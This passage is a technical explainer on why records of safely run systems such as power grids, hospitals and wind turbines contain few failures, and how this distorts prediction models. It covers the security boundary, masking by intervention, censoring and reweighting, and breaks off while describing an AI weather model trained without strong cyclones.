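# Why records of safe operation contain few failures, and how simulated stress tests supply them

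## Safe operation, failure states and the data that operators keep

Engineers run power grids, aircraft, road vehicles and cloud computing services with a margin of safety, and they intervene when the margin gets thin. These systems therefore seldom fail, and their logs contain many records of normal operation but few of failure or recovery. This makes it hard to use the logs to build or check a model that has to work in an emergency. The usual remedy is *stress testing*, in which engineers deliberately expose a system, or more often a computer simulation of it, to harsher or rarer conditions than it normally meets. These tests provide examples of failure that are missing from the logs.

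The power grid is a useful example because electrical engineers have an unusually exact definition of a safe state. Suppose a grid operator (the organisation that runs a high-voltage network and balances supply against demand minute by minute) wants a fast model that labels the grid's current condition *secure* or *insecure*. The operator already has simulation software that can determine this, but it is too slow to check every fault that might occur in every condition the grid might reach.

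### Two lines and a town

An *operating point* is the complete setting of a system at one moment. For a grid, it consists of the output of every generator, the demand at every location and the voltages throughout the network.

In a very small example grid, a town draws 150 megawatts (MW) through two identical lines, each of which can carry 100 MW without overheating. Each line carries 75 MW, and every meter in the control room reads normal. Then lightning strikes one line and it trips, meaning that its protective switches disconnect it. All 150 MW immediately shift to the other line, which is 50% more than it can safely carry. Unless somebody reduces the flow quickly, that line trips too and the town loses power.

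Engineers call the loss of a component a *contingency*. The *N-1 rule* requires a grid of N components to stay within its limits after the loss of any single one. The small grid passes at a demand of 90 MW, since either line can carry the whole load alone, but fails at 150 MW, even while both lines are working. An operating point is *secure* if the grid stays within its limits both now and after any credible fault, and *insecure* otherwise.

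Adding a generator in the town makes the example more realistic and less obvious. The generator is one more component that can fail.

| Town's demand | Local generation | Flow on each line now | Highest line flow after one loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 MW | none | 45 MW | 90 MW (a line trips) | secure |
| 150 MW | none | 75 MW | 150 MW (a line trips) | insecure |
| 150 MW | 60 MW | 45 MW | 90 MW (a line trips) | secure |
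| 210 MW | 120 MW | 45 MW | 105 MW (the generator fails) | insecure |

Three of the four operating points have the same 45 MW on each line, less than half the limit, but one of the three is insecure. Nobody could tell which one from the line meters alone. If *d* is demand and *g* is local generation, the grid is secure when *d* − *g* ≤ 100 and *d* ≤ 200. On a chart of *d* against *g*, these two conditions form a bent line, called the *security boundary*, that separates secure points from insecure ones.

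The European Commission's regulation on the operation of transmission grids divides the insecure side further. A grid is in an *alert state* when it is within its limits but could not cope with some contingency on the operator's list, and in an *emergency state* when it already violates a limit. Without the generator, the town's grid is in the alert state when demand is between 100 and 200 MW and in the emergency state above that. Available remedies also count under the regulation. If a line can tolerate 120 MW for a quarter of an hour and a reserve generator can start in ten minutes, a demand of 120 MW still qualifies as normal.

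In a real network, the boundary is a surface in a space with many dimensions. *A Dataset Generation Toolbox for Dynamic Security Assessment* (Giraud, Charles and colleagues, 2025) describes an operating point by the power of every generator but one, the voltage at every generator and the demand at every node; the power flow equations determine the rest. The paper also separates two requirements that the small example combines, and a grid can meet either one without the other. An operating point is *feasible* if it violates no limit in steady conditions, and *stable* if the grid settles again after a small disturbance.

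Stability has its own measure. After a disturbance the grid oscillates in several patterns at once, and each pattern grows or shrinks in proportion to e^(σt) while it swings at angular frequency ω. Its damping ratio is

ζ = −σ / √(σ² + ω²).

An oscillation dies away if ζ is positive and grows if ζ is negative, and a single growing oscillation can bring down the whole system. With σ = −0.2 per second and ω = 4 radians per second, ζ is about 5%. Giraud and colleagues label a point secure if it is feasible and the ζ of its least damped oscillation exceeds a chosen minimum. Their case studies leave out contingencies for simplicity, so their test for "secure" is narrower than the N-1 rule.

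### Why simulation alone is too slow

Grid operators simulate faults all the time. NERC writes reliability standards for North American grids, and its *Transmission Operations* standard requires a "real-time assessment" at least once every 30 minutes. According to ReliabilityFirst's *Documenting Real time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020), a person makes this assessment using software output, and judges both the current state of the grid and the state it would be in after a contingency. PJM, which serves about a fifth of the United States, runs "what if" cases all day long, according to its *Markets & Operations* page.

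Whether simulation takes too long depends on how many outages are checked and on the hardware available. Checking one operating point against a list of single outages is routine. Pairs of outages are harder because 1,000 components make 499,500 pairs, but enough hardware makes even these manageable. *Achievements*, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), reports solving a million double outages on the western North American grid within half a minute, using 10,240 processor cores. Based on the speed-up the laboratory gives, the same job would take about three and a half days on one core.

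The computing time comes mainly from the number of operating points and from simulating the grid's motion after each fault instead of calculating only where it settles. Giraud and colleagues call doing this exhaustively "intractable". Hendrik Hamann, chief AI scientist for innovation, science and security at Brookhaven National Laboratory, puts the number of plausible future grid conditions in the billions. "Today we only analyze a few," he said in a July 2026 talk described in Stony Brook University's *Stony Brook AI Expert Highlights Grid Innovation at Genesis Mission Summit*. His group trains models to imitate the physics, which has sped up some analyses by as much as 1,000 times. Brookhaven now leads a $14.2 million project with the goal of simulating a billion scenarios in 24 hours.

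Even a billion simulations a day would not cover every operating point. A grid with 20 adjustable settings, each tried at ten values, has 10²⁰ operating points, which would take about 270 million years to simulate at that rate, so someone still has to choose which ones to run.

Instead of simulating every operating point, engineers can simulate a manageable number, label each one, and fit a labelling model that predicts labels for the others. The model can be simple. Giraud and colleagues cite one project that used a decision tree, a sequence of threshold questions, to derive rules for preventing voltage collapse on the French grid. Another tree sorted operating points by whether the generators' rotors stayed within 180 degrees of each other ten seconds after protection equipment had cleared a fault. How well such a tree works depends heavily on the examples used to fit it.

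### What the operator records

*Operational data* are the measurements and logs that accumulate while a system does its ordinary work. In a grid control room, most of them are sensor readings. PJM receives data from hundreds of thousands of points every four seconds, or nearly eight million readings a year from each point. Alarms record when a reading crossed a threshold. Operators' actions are also recorded, in forms such as those listed in NERC's standard, which include dated logs, time-stamped voice recordings, records of orders to generators, and switching schedules. Maintenance crews log what they inspected and replaced. Incident reports, which investigators write after something has gone wrong, are the scarcest material and often the most informative.

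The standard prohibits operators from staying beyond certain critical limits for longer than a set time, and requires them to keep evidence of any excursion. An operator that had no excursions may instead submit a statement that none occurred. The record of a year without excursions may therefore contain only that statement rather than data.

Engineers use these records to *train* a model, adjusting it until its outputs match known answers, and to *validate* it, comparing its outputs with the answers in cases they held back. When the same logs serve both purposes, a gap in the logs makes the model less reliable in the missing cases, and validation can't detect the problem because it lacks those cases too.

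The sensor stream contains operating points but not the labels that the labelling model also needs. Sensors can show that each line carries 75 MW, but unless a line happens to trip, somebody must run a simulation to work out that the grid would not survive losing one. A "historical" dataset for this task is therefore partly synthetic from the start.

The labels are also imbalanced. Giraud and colleagues note that grids spend nearly all their time in stable conditions, so most recorded operating points are stable, and a classifier trained on them has gaps where the critical cases lie. Yet the insecure region is much larger than the secure one in the space of all possible settings. Setting generators and voltages at random would mostly produce insecure grids, even though the archive contains almost none.

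### Scenarios, simulators and near misses

A *scenario* is a starting state together with the disturbances that follow it. For example, the town's grid might start in a secure state, with 150 MW of demand and 60 MW of local generation. Lightning then trips one line, and half a minute later the generator fails, so the remaining line must carry all 150 MW. The N-1 rule does not cover this case, because the grid lost two components. The European Commission calls such a coincidence of unconnected losses an *out-of-range contingency*. It calls several losses with a common cause an *exceptional contingency*, as when a tower that carries both lines collapses.

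A *simulator* is a program that uses a description of a system and the equations that govern it to calculate how a scenario would unfold. Tests on real equipment can supply some of the same information. European rules provide for operational tests, some of them meant to gather information about a grid "under abnormal system conditions", but no operator will cause a city-wide blackout to obtain training data.

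The *system under test* is the model, controller or machine whose failures the testers want to find. It can differ from the system that the simulator represents. In the running example, the simulator represents the grid, but the system under test is the labelling model, whose worst failure is to label an insecure operating point "secure". If the grid collapses in a scenario and the model had given due warning, the scenario counts as a success for the model.

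A *near miss* is an event that came close to failure without becoming one. Suppose the town is drawing 105 MW with no local generation when one of its two lines trips. The other line runs 5% over its limit for six minutes, until an operator starts the generator, and no customer notices. The log now holds a few dozen readings above the limit and an example of an operator bringing the line back within it. For many kinds of failure, near misses are the closest thing operators have to real evidence.

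### AI in the control room

How well such models cope with emergencies matters more as utilities come to rely on them. In December 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Load-Bearing*, a study of AI in American infrastructure. In it, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid and that adoption is outrunning the safeguards. They expect AI gradually to displace human labour, which would leave people fewer opportunities to step in or reverse course.

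The industry's own account is more modest. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (an RTO is a regional grid operator), Khan (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, lists uses such as planning outages, improving forecasts, assessing the health of transformers and helping to train operators. "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid," Khan adds. The two accounts are compatible, since Khan describes present practice and Pendleton and colleagues describe where the field is heading. A wrong label can still do damage when a person is in charge, because an operator who sees "secure" on the screen has less reason to look further.

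Checking what the software did can be hard even afterwards. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who thinks that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or why it acted as it did. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI struggles with cascading failures if it was built for the kind of uncertainty that statistics can represent. In a cascading failure, each loss overloads the next component, and events soon go beyond what the training data covered.

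### Rare failures and excluded failures

Failures can be scarce in the logs because they seldom happen, or because somebody prevents them. The difference decides whether more data would help.

Two lightning strikes that take out both of the town's lines within a minute are merely rare, because dispatchers cannot prevent them. They might happen once in 50 years, and the sensors record them when they do. An analyst who needs examples can wait, or can pool the logs of 500 similar towns and expect about ten cases a year.

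Now suppose the dispatcher raises the local generator's output whenever the flow into the town approaches 100 MW. Without this, the inflow might reach 120 MW one evening every week, but the logs never show it because the dispatcher always prevents it. If a dangerous state would arise on a given day with probability *p* without intervention, and operators let a fraction *s* of such states occur, then *n* days of logs contain about *n* × *p* × *s* examples. Collecting logs for more days can make up for a small *p*, but if *s* is zero, the logs will contain no examples however many days they cover.

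Those missing evenings are especially important for the labelling model because an inflow of 120 MW is just across the security boundary from the town's usual states during its busiest hours. Pooling the logs of 500 well-run towns would add the double lightning strikes but no such evenings.

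## How safe operation removes failures from the record

A dispatcher who starts a generator whenever the inflow nears 100 MW acts as a filter between the states a grid could reach and the states in its log. There are other filters, and one formula describes them all. Let *p*(*x*) be the density of states *x* that would arise if nothing held the system back, in other words how often each state would occur. The *selection function* *s*(*x*) is the probability that such a state does arise and leaves a usable record. The density of states in the log is then

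*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) *s*(*x*) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the integral of *p*(*x*)*s*(*x*) over all states and makes the total equal 1. If *s* were the same everywhere, even a very small *s* would do little harm, because the log would be a thinner but fair sample. In a well-run system, though, *s* is close to 1 for ordinary states and falls towards zero as states become more dangerous.

The formula treats a filtered state as absent. This is a simplification when a dispatcher does the filtering, because the meters still record that hour. The log for that evening shows an inflow of 95 MW with the generator on. Apart from the order to start the generator, the entry looks like any other safe hour, and it doesn't show that the inflow would have reached 120 MW without the generator.

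### Margins keep the state away from the boundary

The French grid operator, RTE (2025), defines system safety first of all as the ability to keep frequency, voltage and current within normal ranges, including after standard hazards. In the town with two lines and no local generation, the N-1 rule limits demand to 100 MW, and planners who allow 10 MW for forecasting errors will limit it to 90 MW. The log therefore contains no demand above 90 MW, although the two lines could physically carry 200 MW. A security boundary of 91 MW would fit the log as well as one of 190 MW, so an analyst could not tell from the log alone which was correct.

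Safe operation also keeps poorly damped oscillations out of the record. Giraud and colleagues note that grids usually run with the damping ratio of their weakest oscillation above a set minimum. Za'ter, Sajadi and Hodge (2024) give a minimum of 3% for Entergy, a utility in the southern United States, in *Semi-Supervised Multi-Task Learning Based Framework for Power System Security Assessment*. A grid that always meets this requirement supplies no examples of damping ratios between 3% and zero, the point below which oscillations grow.

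Few severe failures remain in European incident records. The *ICS 2024 Annual Report* (2025) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, lists 11,892 events for the year. In 8,602 of them, the grid stayed in its normal state. Another 3,260 were at the alert level, which includes violations of the N-1 rule. Only 30 reached the two highest levels, emergency and blackout, and all 30 came from a single blackout in the Balkans on 21 June. A year of operation in about 35 countries therefore gave researchers only one independent example of a severe failure. Milder events are plentiful but rather alike, since 8,643 of the year's events were voltage violations, an especially large number of them in Sweden.

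### Interventions hide what would have happened

In *masking by intervention*, an operator or a machine acts when a safety margin runs out, so the record shows a state approaching a limit but not what would have happened without the action. Statisticians write *Y*₁ for the outcome with an action and *Y*₀ for the outcome without it. Each event has only one of these outcomes, and with vigilant operators it is nearly always *Y*₁.

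Suppose the flow on a line would exceed its limit in 1 hour in 1,000 if nobody acted, or about nine hours a year, and operators prevent 99% of these overloads. The log then contains an overload in 1 hour in 100,000, or about once in 11 years. This rate is correct for the line and its operators together, but it understates the hazard of the line alone by a factor of 100. This difference matters when someone uses the rate to decide whether the operators are still needed.

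Protective equipment acts faster than any operator. In *Leveraging the sparse data for large power transmission blackouts*, Dobson (2025) explains that it detects a short circuit and disconnects the line within a few cycles, each a sixtieth of a second. Dobson took 19 years of public records from the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the high-voltage network in the American Northwest, and grouped the outages on connected lines that began in the same minute. Of 11,836 groups, 93% consisted of a single line. These records show in detail how a fault ends when protection works, but they contain very little about what a short circuit would do if it lasted several seconds. The remaining 7% are valuable despite their small number because they reflect stuck circuit breakers and mistaken trips, which Dobson considers very hard to model in detail for a whole network.

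### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

A well-known case of masking comes from a mid-1990s research project that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project. One method produced readable rules, including the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

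Asthmatic patients with pneumonia really did die less often than other patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked well. A hospital that sent them home because of the rule would have taken away the treatment that kept their death rate low. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of asthmatic patients would die with ordinary care and 8% die in intensive care, while 11% of other patients die. The records would show the 8% and the 11%, but not the 20%.

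The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted risk factors. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.) The researchers chose logistic regression anyway. It had picked up the asthma pattern too, but they could find the weight for asthma and change its sign. They also knew ways to fix asthma in the neural networks, but they worried about similar patterns that they had not thought of and could not look for. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk.

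Other conditions showed the same pattern as asthma. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) examined pneumonia records from 1989. The odds of death were 20% lower for patients with a history of asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain. Hospital records contain only what the paper calls *effective* risk, which is the risk that remains after everything people did to reduce a patient's *underlying* risk.

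Recording who went to intensive care and comparing patients who received the same treatment would only partly fix the problem. Asthmatic patients probably also watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, and a hospital's treatment records would not show this. The comparison also needs asthmatic patients who got ordinary care, and there may be hardly any. Assigning care at random would supply them, but Caruana and colleagues point out that this is usually unethical. Similarly, a grid operator can't leave half of its overloads uncorrected to get a comparison.

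Interventions sometimes leave a trace in the record. If doctors begin a treatment when a blood value crosses a round number, the death rate may drop abruptly at that number, and Lengerich and colleagues built a method that searches for such abrupt changes. Patients just below and just above the threshold are otherwise much alike, so the size of the change roughly indicates how the treatment affects them. It doesn't indicate how the treatment affects patients far above the threshold, whom doctors nearly always treat.

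### Maintenance replaces parts before they fail

A good maintenance crew replaces a bearing before it breaks. Each bearing has some lifetime *T*, but the crew can log only the earlier of *T* and its replacement age *C*, and which came first. If the replacement came first, the crew knows only that *T* was longer than *C*. Statisticians call such a lifetime *censored*.

Replacement on a fixed schedule does limited damage. Suppose a crew installs 1,000 bearings and replaces the survivors at ten years, by which time 180 have failed. The log supports a good estimate of the risk at every age up to ten. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, gives the share surviving to age *t* as

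*S*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *dᵢ* / *nᵢ*),

where the product runs over every age up to *t* at which a bearing failed, *dᵢ* is the number that failed at that age, and *nᵢ* is the number still in service just before. At ten years *S* is 0.82. Beyond ten years there are no bearings left in service to count, so the log cannot show whether the other 820 would have lasted two more years or 20.

The record is more misleading when the crew replaces the parts that look bad. Suppose that 10 bearings in 100 would fail this year and that vibration checks catch nine of them, so the log has one failure. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the year's risk is then about 1%, because the method treats the nine replaced bearings as typical of the rest. Without the checks, the risk would have been 10%, and the error grows as inspections catch more of the failing bearings.

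Models that predict failures need several histories that run from healthy operation to failure, and these are scarce. *Boosting field data using synthetic SCADA datasets for wind turbine condition monitoring* (Milani, Zappalá and colleagues, 2024) reports one gearbox failure in sensor data from nine wind turbines between January 2017 and August 2022, or about 50 turbine-years.

### Feedback holds the variables steady

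Voltage regulators, cruise controls and cooling systems all measure a quantity and push it back towards a target. They keep that quantity nearly constant despite disturbances of many sizes, which removes the variation engineers need to work out how the system responds. Working this out while the controller is running is called *closed-loop identification*.

Let *y* be the distance of a voltage from its target, *u* the control input and *e* a random disturbance. From one time step to the next,

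*y*(*t*+1) = *a* *y*(*t*) + *b* *u*(*t*) + *e*(*t*).

Here *a* describes what the voltage does by itself and *b* describes the effect of the control. If the controller always sets *u* = −*K* *y*, the equation becomes

*y*(*t*+1) = (*a* − *bK*) *y*(*t*) + *e*(*t*),

and the log reveals only the combination *a* − *bK*. Take *K* = 1. A system with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.5 gives 0.4, and so does a system with *a* = 1.4 and *b* = 1. With the same disturbances, their voltage and control logs would be identical. Now the controller fails. In the first system a deviation shrinks to about a third of its size within ten steps, and in the second it grows 29-fold. Any number of years of logs with the controller running would leave an engineer unable to say which system this was.

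The record lacks *persistent excitation*, meaning inputs that keep varying in enough independent ways. In this example *u* is always a fixed multiple of *y*, so the two never vary independently. An engineer can fix that by adding a small known test signal to *u* and measuring the response, which yields *b* and then *a*. Changing *K* once would also work, since it provides a second equation. In real systems, some of this variation occurs whenever somebody adjusts a setting, so the information is seldom lost entirely. But operators will accept only small test signals on a live system, and the response to a small signal shows how the system behaves near its target. Far from the target, where equipment reaches its limits, *a* and *b* may be quite different.

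### Failures that leave poor records

Some failures still reach the record, but they are often recorded badly, partly because they are short. Milani and colleagues write that periods of faulty operation in wind turbine data are generally much shorter than healthy ones. Routine data cleaning can shrink them further. The researchers discarded about a quarter of their data, mostly because the turbines were idling but also because some sensor values were impossible, and then converted ten-minute readings into six-hour ones. Six-hour readings suit a gearbox that wears out over months, but if each value is an average, a 30-degree temperature rise that lasts an hour becomes a rise of five degrees.

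Even a very large failure can be hard to reconstruct. On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. An expert panel of 49 people investigated until March 2026. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that it could not find out why some generating units had tripped before the blackout, because the owners had no fault recordings. The panel also could not put many of the events in exact order, because they happened within a very short time and the clocks on some equipment did not agree closely enough. It warned that its list of events might be missing some trips.

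Confidentiality also made data harder to obtain. A month after the blackout, ENTSO-E told the Spanish government in *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025) that generating companies and local distributors were reluctant to share their data and were citing legal duties of confidentiality. Some of the information was still missing when the panel wrote its first report that autumn, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. A researcher who asks a company for data on an ordinary breakdown lacks the legal mandate and the attention of two governments that this investigation had.

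Smaller events may never enter a shared database. The European incident report covers only events that meet its criteria, and ENTSO-E says it is not a complete record. Labels can be poor too. In the few rows of Bonneville data that Dobson reproduces, a line went out for three hours on a wet and windy January morning, and both the dispatcher and the field crew listed the cause as "unknown". In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a recorded heart rate of zero because nobody measured it or somebody assumed it was normal.

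Poor recording multiplies the effect of the other filters. If 1% of overloads get past the operators and half of those leave a usable record, *s* is 0.5%, and the overload appears in the record once in 23 years instead of once in 11.

### Weighting the record back

An analyst who knows *s* can undo some of the filtering by giving each record a weight of 1/*s*(*x*), so that a state with a 1% chance of entering the log counts 100 times. Since *p* is proportional to *q*/*s*, the true average of any quantity *f*, such as the cost of the damage, is

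E*ₚ*[*f*] = E*_q*[*f*/*s*] / E*_q*[1/*s*],

where E*ₚ* is an average over all the states that would arise and E*_q* an average over those in the log. Statisticians call this *inverse probability weighting*.

The line with an overload in 1 hour in 1,000 shows what weighting can do. Suppose severe overloads would also occur in 10 hours out of 100,000, but an automatic scheme prevents them all. The table leaves out the hours that interventions made safe.

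| Flow if nothing intervened | Hours that would arise | *s* | Expected hours in the log | After weighting by 1/*s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| within the limit | 99,890 | 1 | 99,890 | 99,890 |
| up to 20% over | 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| more than 20% over | 10 | 0 | 0 | no records to weight |

Weighting corrects the middle row only on average. If overloads arise independently, there is a 37% chance that the log contains none, which makes the estimate zero. If the log contains two, the estimate is 200. The typical relative error is 1/√*n*, where *n* is the expected number of records, so reducing it to 10% takes 100 records, or about 1,140 years. The analyst also has to know *s*. If the operators prevent 99.5% of overloads and the analyst assumes 99%, the estimate will be half the correct value. Checking that percentage requires replaying events without the intervention, because it concerns overloads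 that did not happen.

Weighting cannot correct the bottom row, because the log would contain no severe overloads even if they would otherwise have arisen in 1,000 hours instead of 10. A count of how often the automatic scheme acted would help a little, but would not show how far the flow would have risen or what would have broken. The weighted average covers only states that had some chance of entering the log, and nothing in the result indicates this omission. Extending it to severe overloads requires knowledge from another source, such as the physical equations in a simulator.

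### Whether more years of data would help

Waiting longer would in principle add failures to the record when *s* is small but positive, though it would take 1,140 years, and would add none when *s* is zero.

Records from elsewhere are more promising if people there behave differently. If a neighbouring town's dispatcher tolerates an inflow of 120 MW for a while, that town's *s* is positive at 120 MW, where the first town's is zero. But the neighbour's records apply to the first town only if both towns respond in the same way to the loss of a line, and the neighbour's dispatcher may tolerate 120 MW because the lines there are newer and stronger.

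The system also changes while a long record accumulates, which further weakens the record. Lengerich and colleagues compared three datasets that together cover three decades in one hospital's intensive care units. Some distortions faded over time, but others persisted. In all three datasets, the risk of death falls once blood sodium rises above 150 milliequivalents per litre, a dangerous level at which doctors give more fluids. For creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, the distortion grew as treatment improved, making the underlying risk harder to see in the newer data.

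Grids also change. The number of alert-level events in Europe rose to 3,260 in 2024, mainly because of the voltage violations, after peaking at 815 in the previous four years. An average over all five years would not describe any of them well. According to ENTSO-E, the Iberian blackout was the first in the continental European grid in which generators disconnected one after another while voltages rose, so the archives held no earlier example. If grid operators successfully carry out the expert panel's recommendations, which are meant to prevent similar events, the archives may never contain a second example.

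## What prediction models learn when failures are missing

A labelling model trained on the log of a well-run grid can be badly wrong about insecure points and still score very well on that log.

### Accuracy hides missed failures

Suppose 1 operating point in 10,000 is insecure. A program that labels every point "secure" is right 99.99% of the time but never gives a warning. A useful model can easily have lower accuracy, as this comparison on a million operating points, 100 of them insecure, shows.

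| Model | Insecure points caught | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| labels everything "secure" | 0 | 0 | 99.99% |
| catches 90% of insecure points, with false alarms on 1% of secure ones | 90 | 9,999 | 99.00% |

Anyone who chose by accuracy would choose the first model. *Recall*, the share of insecure points that a model catches, ranks them correctly, at 0% and 90%. Gillioz, Dubuis and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Detection with Machine Learning Algorithms in Large-Scale Power Grids*, compared nine algorithms for spotting false readings from power plants, and used a score that takes false alarms into account too:

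F₂ = 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP).

TP is the number of anomalies caught, FN the number missed and FP the number of false alarms. A missed anomaly counts four times as much as a false alarm, and a model that catches nothing scores zero. The score depends on how common anomalies are. The researchers made them common by altering 10% of the hours in a synthetic dataset. At that share, the second model in the table would score 0.90, but at a share of 1 in 10,000 it scores 0.04.

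Models that predict a quantity have the same problem, because engineers usually judge them by their average error. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that tropical cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the points in global climate simulations. It compares two AI weather models, GenCast and FourCastNet 3, whose global errors were almost equal. GenCast's average error was several per cent lower around cyclones, but it underestimated their peak winds by more than FourCastNet 3 did at short and medium range. Even an average taken only around cyclones therefore hid an error in their most dangerous feature.

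Training usually minimises an average as well. A classifier that has learned only the base rate gives every operating point a 0.01% chance of being insecure. Its average log loss, a common training penalty, is about 0.001, compared with 0.69 if it gave every point a 50% chance. Learning to tell secure points from insecure ones perfectly would reduce the penalty by only another 0.001.

### Why a few failures teach so little

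Neural networks learn by *gradient descent*. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and calculates how a small change to each of the network's parameters would affect the result on each example. It then adjusts the parameters according to the average of these effects, which are called gradients. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) proves a theorem about how noisy this average becomes when only a small share of the examples is informative.

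Let *Y* be the gradient of one parameter on a randomly chosen example, *μ* its true average, and *r* the share of examples that are critical, meaning that they carry useful information about failure. One way to estimate *μ* is to average *Y* over all *n* examples in a batch. Another is to set *Y* to zero for every normal example and still divide by *n*. The theorem has two assumptions:

- Normal examples contribute zero on average: E[*Y* · 1(normal)] = 0.
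- The squared gradient is independent of whether an example is critical: E[*Y*² · 1(critical)] = *r* E[*Y*²].

Here 1(·) equals 1 if the example is of the named kind and 0 otherwise. Under the first assumption, both estimates are right on average. Under both assumptions,

Var(all examples) ≥ (1/*r*) · Var(critical examples only).

The variance per example of the second estimate is *r* E[*Y*²] − *μ*². Since *r* is at most 1, this is no more than *r*(E[*Y*²] − *μ*²), which is *r* times the variance of the first.

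In a simple example, a batch has a million records, about 100 of them critical. Each critical record pushes a parameter up by 1, and each normal record pushes it up or down by 1 at random. The critical records add up to about +100. The normal records cancel out in the long run, but in a single batch their sum is typically about 1,000 away from zero, ten times the total from the critical records. If the engineer drops the normal records, the only noise left comes from the number of critical records in the batch, which is typically within about 10 of 100. The noise is then 100 times smaller and the variance 10,000 times smaller, as the theorem requires for *r* = 0.0001.

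But dropping normal records doesn't create failures. If the log contains no critical records, the second estimate is zero and the network learns nothing about failure.

The assumptions fit Liu and Feng's problem, which was to train the simulated cars around a self-driving car to behave dangerously, because those cars learn nothing from uneventful driving. Liu and Feng add that neither assumption has to hold strictly in practice, and that the second is most plausible early in training, when the parameters are still random. For the labelling model, the two assumptions tend to hold at different times. Early on, the secure points all push the model towards answering "secure", so their contribution is far from zero. Later, the model labels them correctly and their average contribution is close to zero, but their squared gradient is too, so they add less noise than the theorem assumes. The 10,000-fold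 penalty therefore indicates how bad the problem can get, and it will be smaller for many classifiers.

Engineers often respond by repeating the rare examples or giving them more weight. According to Liu and Feng, existing methods of this kind usually handle fewer than 1,000 normal examples per rare one, but in safety-critical driving tasks the ratio often exceeds a million. The ratio also rises as vehicles get safer.

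Near misses belong among the critical examples. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, argues that crash data alone may not work. If the goal is a low crash rate, the training program needs both drives that ended in a crash and drives that narrowly avoided one, because it has to compare what earned a penalty with what earned a reward. The uneventful start of a recorded crash, however, may contain nothing useful.

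The labelling model needs examples on both sides of the security boundary for a similar reason. In the town without local generation, a secure point at 99 MW of demand and an insecure one at 101 MW would locate the boundary to within 2 MW.

### When the log contains no failures at all

Chang and Sapsis (2025), in *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, studied what happens when the training data contain no extreme events. Suppose each record independently has a probability of at most *δ* of being a failure. The chance that *n* records contain no failure is then at least (1 − *δ*)ⁿ, and this is at least *p* as long as

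*n* ≤ log *p* / log(1 − *δ*).

For *δ* = 0.0001 and *p* = 0.95, the limit is 512 records, or about three weeks of hourly readings. A real log can go much longer without a failure, because consecutive hours resemble each other and so vary less than independent samples would, and because operators prevent many failures.

The theorem then concerns the predicted distribution of outcomes, for example how much demand the town will lose and how often. It measures the gap between the predicted and the true distribution by the *Wasserstein distance* *W*₁, the smallest average amount by which one would have to shift the outcomes in one distribution to obtain the other. Let *I* be the size of the model's total error inside the failure region, with each state weighted by its probability and with overestimates cancelling underestimates. Let *O* be the same quantity for all other states. If *O* ≤ *C* ·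 *I* for some *C* below 1, then

*W*₁ ≥ (1 − *C*) · *I*.

This follows because the distance between two distributions is at least the difference between their averages. That difference is the error inside the failure region plus the error outside it, and the outside error can cancel at most a fraction *C* of the inside error.

Suppose the town loses all 150 MW in 1 hour out of 10,000 and otherwise loses nothing, and the model predicts no loss in that hour. Then *I* is 0.015 MW. If the model wrongly predicts an average loss of 0.003 MW over the other hours, *C* is 0.2 and the distance is at least 0.012 MW. The true average loss is only 0.015 MW, so the model has missed most of the risk even though the distance is small.

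Chang and Sapsis call a model that meets the condition *data-consistent*. The condition requires ordinary states to contribute less total error than failures, even though ordinary states are 9,999 times as common. It also assumes that the model is wrong about failures. A model that extrapolated correctly would have *I* = 0, and the bound would disappear. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether models can extrapolate, but it does show that a close fit to ordinary states cannot make up for a bad prediction of failures.

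In a small test, Chang and Sapsis trained a neural network on 100 points from a surface with several peaks, keeping all the points away from the narrowest peak. The network fitted the sampled area well but missed that peak. Their remedy, η-learning, adds outside knowledge of how often extreme outcomes occur.

### An AI weather model trained without strong cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested extrapolation on a much larger model. A *gray swan* is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. They took FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts global weather in six-hour steps, and trained it on five versions of the weather record for 1979–2015:

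- the full record;
- the record without any sample in which air pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the top three of the five grades of hurricane strength;
- the record with equally many samples removed at random, but with all the strong cyclones kept;
- the record without strong cyclones in the western Pacific;
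- the record without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

The third version was a control, because removing the strong cyclones also removed a quarter of the data. The researchers trained five models on each version from different random starting values and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

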